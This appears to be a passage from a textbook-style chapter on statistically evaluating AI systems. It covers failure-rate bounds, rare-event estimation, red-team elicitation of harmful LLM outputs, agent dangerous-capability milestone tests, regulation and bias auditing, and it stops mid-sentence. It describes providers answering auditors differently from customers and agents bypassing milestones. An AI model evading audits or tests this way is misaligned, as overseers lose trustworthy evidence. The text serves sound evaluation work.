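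Testers can also improve the simulator, or use several and trust the failures they share. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. But a smaller gap may still be too large, and several simulators can share the same mistake. More realistic images may not change how the car behaves, while a tiny timing error can affect whether it stops before reaching a pedestrian. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of the relevant factors: sensor readings, the car's behaviour, its physical motion and safety outcomes.

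Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and reality, then reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs and counting cases close to the pass mark separately. How much agreement a tester needs depends on the purpose. If half of the failures found in a simulator also occur in reality, the simulator can still be an inexpensive source of ideas for track tests. To estimate the risk on real roads, a tester also needs to know how many real failures the simulator misses and how often the simulated scenarios occur on those roads.

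## How likely is a rare failure, and what does a clean test record show?

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, a tester has to draw inputs from the operational distribution, or correct for drawing them from a different one. A well-built system usually passes every test, which gives it a clean record. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on the number of tests.

### No failures in n tests

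Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on an input from real use, and a tester runs $n$ independent tests. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to public test suites for language models. One suite, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such requests passes the whole suite with probability $0.999^{313} \approx 0.731$.

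To get a bound on $p$, the tester asks which values of $p$ would make a clean record unlikely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true failure probability $p$ were above $p_U$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $p_U$. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a false bound at most one time in twenty, and not the chance that this particular system is below the bound. Calculating that chance would require assuming which values of $p$ were plausible before testing.

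For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. This gives the rule of three:

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

AdvBench, another common suite, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The rule of three gives 0.58%.

The table shows how often a system passes every test, and how many tests it must pass without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below each level.

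| True failure probability | Passes 520 tests | Passes 2,100 tests | Passes 10,000 tests | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The same reasoning works when some tests fail. If $k$ tests fail, the tester finds the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. This value is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. One failure in 520 tests raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

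*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound as an acceptance test for control policies that a supplier delivers as sealed software. The buyer accepts a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below an agreed limit. A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 59 clean episodes. An episode counts as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task. Unfinished tasks count because a policy that ended every episode immediately would otherwise have a perfect safety record.

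Much stricter limits are impractical to verify by testing. In aviation, a safety-critical function may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support that limit. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot in practice demonstrate such small failure probabilities, because it would take too many trials.

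A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ clean tests the chance that the next $n$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is just over one half. A thousand clean runs justify roughly even odds on another thousand.

### What the bound assumes

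The formula treats the tests as independent, but suites often contain many versions of a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts were 52 templates with ten wordings each. If all the wordings of a template always led to the same result, the tester would really have run 52 tests, and the bound would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. For weaker links between the results, a rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

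where $m$ is the number of wordings per template and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the bound is 1.1%. In a simulator, independence is easier to arrange. GS and colleagues reset the environment to a fresh random state before each episode and draw new noise every time.

A failure rate also depends on what is counted. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates from this, with 95% confidence, that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would lead to a response that bad. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and published only the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

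The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. For example, a model might fail on every prompt in one language that makes up 0.1% of the test distribution but 20% of real prompts. It would then have a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests, despite failing on a fifth of real prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

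Finally, a test counts only the failures that a human or automated judge notices. If the judge notices a share $s$ of the failures, a clean record bounds $s\,p$, so the bound on $p$ itself is $p_U/s$. For 520 clean prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.72% if the judge catches 80% of bad answers, and to 2.9% if it catches 20%.

### How far a clean record should change a tester's mind

Developers often claim to have halved a failure rate. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the rate is still $p$ or has fallen to $p/2$. A clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

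$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, then 520 clean tests give $\Lambda = 0.073$, and the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 7%. If $p$ is 0.1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Kaur concludes that existing suites are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare ones.

If the higher failure rate, $p$, is 1%, even one failure in 520 tests is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would lead to about five failures, but if $p$ is 0.1%, one failure is evidence for the higher rate.

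Measuring the difference between two models' failure rates takes many more tests than bounding the failure rate of one model. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

Better tests can help more than additional ones. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of $(1-0.1)/(1-0.9) = 9$. With a fixed list of prompts on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The tester therefore has to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.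 The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the red team chooses each prompt based on earlier replies.

### Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000

An upper bound may be enough to accept a system, but engineers who want to compare designs or add up risks need an estimate. The plain method is to draw $n$ inputs from the operational distribution and divide the number of failures by $n$. For small $p$, the estimate has a relative standard error of about

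$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

so a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, that means a million runs. Even then the estimate will be within 10% of the truth only about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 3.8 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing inputs from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. To correct for this, it gives each failure a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is now the probability of input $x$ in real use. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ shows why this works:

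$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it by

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

The braking system fails when a child steps out in clear weather (probability 0.019) or in fog (0.001), but not on a clear road or in fog alone. The tester simulates all four situations equally often, so $q$ is 0.25 for each. A failure in clear weather has a weight of 0.019/0.25 = 0.076, and one in fog has a weight of 0.001/0.25 = 0.004. The average over the four situations is (0.076 + 0.004 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.020, the correct failure probability. This method needs about a nineteenth as many runs as plain sampling for the same precision.

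The ideal proposal would simulate only the two failures, in proportion to their real frequency. Every run would then have a weight of exactly 0.020, and one run would be enough. But the tester would already have to know the failure probability to construct this proposal. If a proposal never includes the child in clear weather, the estimate settles at 0.001, which is twenty times too low, and the tester cannot see the mistake in the results. The method is correct on average only if the proposal $q$ can produce every failure that can happen in real use.

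For a vehicle or aircraft, the weight is a product with one factor for each time step, so small mismatches multiply. A factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, and one run with that weight can dominate the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose a proposal for each state of the simulation. They compared it with plain sampling and with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that here used the same proposal in every state. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and the table shows the average error as a share of the true failure probability.

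| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum could fall either way, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimate of the failure probability was about half the true value in trial after trial, so repeating the procedure would not have exposed the error. Each true value was itself estimated from ten million plain runs. The pendulum failed in only about 196 of those runs, so its true value is uncertain by about 7%.

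### Multilevel splitting

Another approach is to divide a rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose two simulated aircraft pass within 4,000 feet in one run out of ten. One in ten of those runs continues to within 2,000 feet, one in ten of these to within 1,000, and one in ten of these to a near collision. The failure probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001.$$

The tester estimates each factor separately:

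1. Run the simulation many times and save the state whenever the aircraft come within 4,000 feet.
2. Start new runs from those saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and save the states that reach 2,000 feet.
3. Repeat for each level, then multiply the shares of runs that reached the next one.

In the ideal case, 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in total, give a standard error of about 10%, while plain sampling needs a million runs for the same precision. Real savings are smaller because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other. The simulator must also be able to restore a saved state, and failures must develop through the chosen levels. Distance between the aircraft, for example, is a poor guide to a sudden software fault that occurs while they are still far apart.

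### Predicting failures with a surrogate

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) extend Bayesian optimisation from finding failures to estimating their probability. Their statistical model, called a surrogate, predicts whether an input will cause a failure. In each round they choose three new tests:

- an input for which the surrogate is very uncertain;
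- an input on the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- a random input from the predicted failure region, with likely inputs chosen more often.

The first two rules also favour inputs that are likely in real use, though less so in later rounds. At the end, the surrogate replaces the system. Its predictions over a fine grid of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ give the estimate

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

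where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. They described each simulated scene by its angle of descent and distance to the runway. In 999 runs, the method found 571 failures, where plain sampling would have found about six. Its estimate of the failure probability settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 runs for a standard error of 10%.

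Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the accuracy of this estimate is uncertain. On three artificial problems with known answers, the error after 999 runs was below 1%. On one of those problems, which had two separate failure regions, the error after 90 runs was 4% with all three rules and 94% with the boundary rule alone.

The method suits scenes that a few numbers can describe. A grid with 500 values per number has 250,000 points for two numbers and about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ for six. The estimate also depends heavily on $p$. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles centre on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and they say real flight data would give a more realistic estimate.

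### Asking a language model the same question 10,000 times

The elicitation probability of a query $x$, $p_{\text{elicit}}(x)$, is the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A tester who sees only text can estimate it by sending the query repeatedly, and the zero-failure formulas apply. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the upper bound on the elicitation probability is 0.03%.

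Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open-weight models without trying to bypass their safety training. For each request, they collected one response with randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on. A judge model classified the responses as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
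|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe on a single response but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 responses. These figures are very sensitive to the judge's errors. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. A tester should have people read the flagged responses before relying on such a count.

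Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings of the same request.

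The researchers also developed a faster estimator that applies importance sampling to outputs and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This requires the model's weights, so a tester with only query access cannot use it.

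### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may test 1,000 queries before release and then receive a hundred thousand similar ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest elicitation probability among the larger number from the values measured in the smaller test. They convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}}).$$

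The score rises with the probability and spreads out values close to zero. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that $\log S(\psi)$ becomes a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query and calculate the scores.
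2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest corresponds to a share of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to 1 in 100.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1 in $n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

Setting $\log S = -\log n$ gives the forecast score and the elicitation probability that goes with it:

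$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose the fitted line passes through a score of −1.5 at 1 in 100 and −1.0 at 1 in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 6.6%. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast is −0.5, or 19%, for 10,000 queries and 0, or 37%, for 100,000. If the worst of 1,000 test queries produced the behaviour about one time in fifteen, the worst of 100,000 queries in use is forecast to produce it more than one time in three.

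Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is, so a method that more often overestimates has an advantage. But a factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision.

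Jones and colleagues measured elicitation in three ways, which require different access:

| What the tester measures | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|
| Probability of one exact harmful sentence | Token probabilities for a text the tester supplies |
| Probability of a key word within that sentence | Token probabilities, and the option to write the start of the model's answer |
| Share of sampled answers that contain the key word | Text only |

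Most of the accuracy figures come from the exact-sentence version, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. The researchers tried the text-only version on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, usually with 100 samples per query. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. The text-only version needs many samples because a query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% fails to produce the behaviour in 100 samples about 90% of the time, and a measured probability of zero has no usable score. When fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour, the researchers took 500 samples per query.

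Even if no single query is bad, small probabilities accumulate. The chance of at least one harmful output when $n$ queries each receive one answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x_i)\big).$$

With 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, that is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Replaying conversations from real users can bring the two distributions closer, but attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. Even the largest deployments in the study were small enough to simulate, so extending the line to billions of queries assumes that it stays straight far beyond the range anyone has checked.

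### Long tasks with many attempts

An agent may need to pass several milestones to do something dangerous, such as setting up its own servers. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators often test each milestone separately, from a starting state prepared for it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean record on such tests implies about an agent that can keep trying.

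The example comes from a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every run had the same success probability $p$, the probability of forty failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $p = 0.088$, the highest value compatible with the record at 97.5% confidence. The aim is to find how many attempts $B$, each a single try at one milestone, the agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%.

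If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run can begin at any of $B-3$ attempts, so

$$P(\text{completion}) \le (B-3)\,p^4,$$

which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is 10 attempts. After 100 attempts at $p = 0.088$, its chance of finishing would be about 98%, compared with less than 1% for an agent that always starts again. The same forty test results can therefore support very different claims, depending on whether the agent can save its work.

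Both limits hold only if the agent never does better at a milestone in use than it did from the prepared state, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this. An agent might learn from earlier attempts or find a route that skips a milestone. Attempts can also share a hidden cause. If one leaked password made every milestone easy, and such a password existed in 5% of deployments, the agent would finish in about 5% of them, not in 5% multiplied by itself four times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

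### Statistical bounds in regulation

The EU's AI Act requires companies to show before sale that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl propose certifying systems in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the system must withstand. The developer or an independent laboratory then samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is below the authority's limit. Anyone with query access can repeat the test, including after an update.

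For the second stage, they use existing tools for classifiers that return confidence scores. The tools perturb an input at random many times, record the highest score of any wrong label, and fit a normal distribution to those scores. The fitted curve gives the probability that a wrong label will cross a set threshold. The tools then average this probability over many inputs and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1:

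$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level.

Levy and Perl call such bounds "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers may have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. To certify a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin requires about 15,000 inputs even if the measured rate is zero, while the exact zero-failure bound requires 299. For the limit of $10^{-9}$ in their example of an emergency braking system, at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's margin requires $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ inputs and the exact bound 4.6 billion. A laboratory could avoid most of this extra testing by drawing one random input and one random perturbation per test and counting only passes and failures.

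The test would still be somewhat conservative. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, gets through 299 test cases without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good systems but costs more.

The more serious problem is that the fitted curve can underestimate the failure rate. Random samples may miss a narrow region of failures, and a normal distribution fitted to harmless samples will not reveal it. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, small enough for exact calculation, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true values. That is good evidence for moderate failure rates but weak evidence for a limit of one in a billion, where the result depends almost entirely on the far end of the curve. For language models with typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution,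 so Levy and Perl would not issue a certificate.

A regulator could also decide how much evidence to require by comparing how bad each mistake would be, as Kaur suggests. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as not, a clean record has to lower the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one fails half as often. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe rate is again half that, it takes about 92,000.

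Such rules would need better records than companies now publish. In nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact counts of both failures and tests.

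## How can unwanted bias be detected from inputs and outputs alone?

A tester can look for bias by changing a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, in one person's application and checking whether the decision changes. The tester can also compare the decisions that different groups receive on unchanged applications. A model can pass either test and fail the other, so a claim that a system is unbiased means little unless it specifies which test the system passed.

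### One changed applicant or two compared groups

Let $x$ be an application, $x^*$ the same application with a different value of the protected attribute, and $f$ the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The flip rate is the share of applications for which the change alters the decision:

$$F = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq f(x^*)\big).$$

To compare groups, the tester calculates the selection rate $p_g$ of each group $g$ and takes the difference between the highest and the lowest:

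$$G = \max_g p_g - \min_g p_g, \qquad p_g = \Pr\big(f(x) = 1 \mid g\big).$$

If the tester knows the correct answer $y$ for each case, the error rate $\Pr(f(x) \neq y \mid g)$ can replace $p_g$. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) calls $F$ the causal discrimination score and $G$ the group discrimination score.

Suppose 30% of the women and 50% of the men who apply for a loan own their homes, and half of each sex live north of the river.

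| What the model does | Women approved | Men approved | Gap $G$ | Flip rate $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves home owners | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0% |
| Approves women from the north and men from the south | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 100% |

The first model ignores sex but still approves far fewer women. Whether that is unfair depends on whether home ownership is a good reason to lend, which no test of inputs and outputs can settle. The second model approves equal shares of women and men, although every applicant would get the opposite answer if their sex were different.

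Milder versions of the second case occur in practice. Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree that other researchers had designed to avoid sex discrimination when predicting income from US census data. Its selection rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing a person's sex altered the prediction for 11.27% of inputs.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute or a signal of it. Testing with such pairs comes from field experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).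 A later experiment with more than 83,000 applications found a gap of 2.1 points (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*).

A tester can send a hiring model the same CV under two names and compare the answers directly. An employer who received both versions would become suspicious, but a model that keeps no memory between queries processes each one independently. Each pair tests an invariance relation, which is that changing the name should not change the answer, so the tester does not need to know whether the applicant deserves the job.

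Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs of CVs to a screening model, each with a man's name on one version and a woman's on the other. The model gives both versions the same answer in 945 pairs. It accepts only the man's CV in 40 pairs and only the woman's in 15. The net gap is (40 − 15)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points in favour of men.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the pairs with different answers, because the other 945 contribute nothing to the gap. If the model had no preference, each flip would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, and about 27 or 28 would go each way. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

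$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15} \approx 11.4.$$

If there were no real preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more conservative version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 10.5 here. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 points, so the tester can be fairly sure of the gap's direction but not its size.

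The same gap of 2.5 points could come from 325 flips one way and 300 the other, but the statistic would then be only 1.0, which could easily arise by chance. The test also ignores flips that cancel out. With 28 flips against women and 27 against men, it gives no sign of bias, although 55 decisions changed with the name. The flip rate of 5.5% includes these cases, but it needs a baseline because a language model may give two answers to the same CV. If 5% of decisions change when the tester sends identical applications twice, a flip rate of 5.5% is hardly evidence of bias.

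### What else changes with a name

Names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as sex and ethnicity. When Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for hiring, lending and medical triage, they found that perceived social status varied with the intended race. If a model treats Black and white names differently, it may therefore be reacting partly to class. *What's in a Name?* (2024) selected the 40 names that people in surveys had most consistently associated with one race, which makes the racial signal clearer but does not remove the class signal. The distinction matters to an engineer trying to correct the model and to anyone who wants to describe the gap as an effect of race alone, though it hardly matters to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name.

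Smaller details can carry unintended signals too. In the study by Keita and colleagues, writing "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed GPT-3.5's estimated pay gap between men and women by about $500, perhaps because "Mrs." also signals marriage.

Changing only one attribute may also produce an implausible person. If a tester raises an applicant's age from 24 to 60 but leaves work experience at two years, the model may react to the unusual career rather than the age. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention a tool, FairML, that changes related attributes together. This makes the test cases more realistic but can hide some discrimination, because a change in the decision might now come from the added experience. A tester can run both versions and report the results separately.

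### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, generates its own applicants. The user lists the input fields and their permitted values. Themis fills in the fields at random, tries every value of the protected attribute, and records whether the decision changes. It stops when the margin of error

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{r}}$$

falls below a limit set by the user. Here $\hat p$ is the share of applicants with a changed decision so far, $r$ is the number of applicants tried, and $z$ depends on the confidence level. For a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, 664 random applicants are always enough.

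The result is the flip rate over all possible combinations of values, including some that no real applicant has. To estimate the flip rate in real use, the tester has to supply Themis with applicants drawn from the operational distribution.

Random sampling is a slow way to collect examples if few applicants are affected. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, therefore added a local search in their tool, Aequitas:

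1. Draw applicants at random, try each value of the protected attribute, and save every applicant whose decision changes.
2. Starting from a saved applicant, raise or lower one other field by one unit, such as working hours from 40 to 41, and test the new applicant in the same way.
3. If the decision still depends on the protected attribute, save the new applicant and make that field and direction more likely choices in later steps.
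4. Continue from the altered applicant, then move on to the next saved one.

The search relies on models giving similar outputs for similar inputs, which means one discriminatory input usually has others nearby. The researchers tried it on six classifiers trained on US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. For four of the classifiers, the table shows the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory.

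| Classifier | Random sampling | Aequitas, most directed version |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |

The 70.32% measures how often the search produced discriminatory inputs, not how common they are overall. Udeshi and colleagues estimated from random samples that about 3.86% of all possible inputs to that classifier were discriminatory. The inputs it found are still useful for repairs, since retraining the classifier with some of them lowered the estimate to 2.89%.

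The directed search generated 357,375 inputs for this classifier. Running that many takes little computing with a small model on the tester's own computer, but it would be expensive with a commercial language model that charges for each query. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes successors to Aequitas that change the local search, including one that uses a genetic algorithm.

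### Error rates in face analysis

Pairs are difficult to make from photographs, because nobody can photograph the same person with a different skin colour. Testers can instead compare error rates between groups if they have labelled images from every group.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* for three commercial services that classified a face as male or female. Existing collections of test images consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (86.2% in one case), so they assembled a set with a better balance of sexes and skin types. The services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, gives these rounded error rates:

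| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 35% | 12% |
| Lighter skin | 7% | less than 1% |

The highest error rate for any of the services was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A tester who looked only at sex or only at skin type would have averaged the worst group's error rate with that of a better one.

A classifier with the four error rates in the table would misclassify only about 7% of images in a test set with 86.2% lighter-skinned people and equal numbers of men and women. The rates are for products sold in 2018, not current ones.

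A company that can identify an auditor's queries can answer them differently from its customers' queries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers can be enough to hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) recommends also auditing through a second source of answers that the company does not control.

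### Finding the worst-performing group

Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 combinations, and a model may treat only one of them badly. Themis searches for sets of attributes, such as sex and race together, whose flip rate exceeds a threshold. Adding an attribute to a set never lowers the flip rate, so once a set exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. This reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148 across the 20 programs that Galhotra and colleagues tested.

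The decision tree designed to avoid sex discrimination had a flip rate of about 11% for sex alone, 52.5% for sex and race, and 77.2% when marital status could change as well. Part of the increase is automatic, because each added attribute creates more altered versions of every applicant and so more chances for the decision to change. To find out whether a particular group fares badly, the tester has to compare the groups' selection or error rates, because a high flip rate for several attributes does not show this.

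Comparing many groups produces false discoveries. If a model treats all 48 groups equally and the tester checks each at the usual 5% level, two or three groups will look biased by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 0.91,$$

assuming the checks are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each group has to pass a threshold of about 0.1%. This is strict and can miss real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags.

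The worst group's gap will also tend to look too large if the tester measures it on the same data used to find the group. If every group has a true error rate of 10% and the tester has 50 people from each, the worst of the 48 groups will typically show an error rate of about 20%. The tester can correct for this by sending new queries for that group alone and reporting only the new result.

Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft of their own paper. They compared the spread between six groups' scores with the difference between two runs on the same input, found a ratio of about 2.4, and took this as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected spreads are

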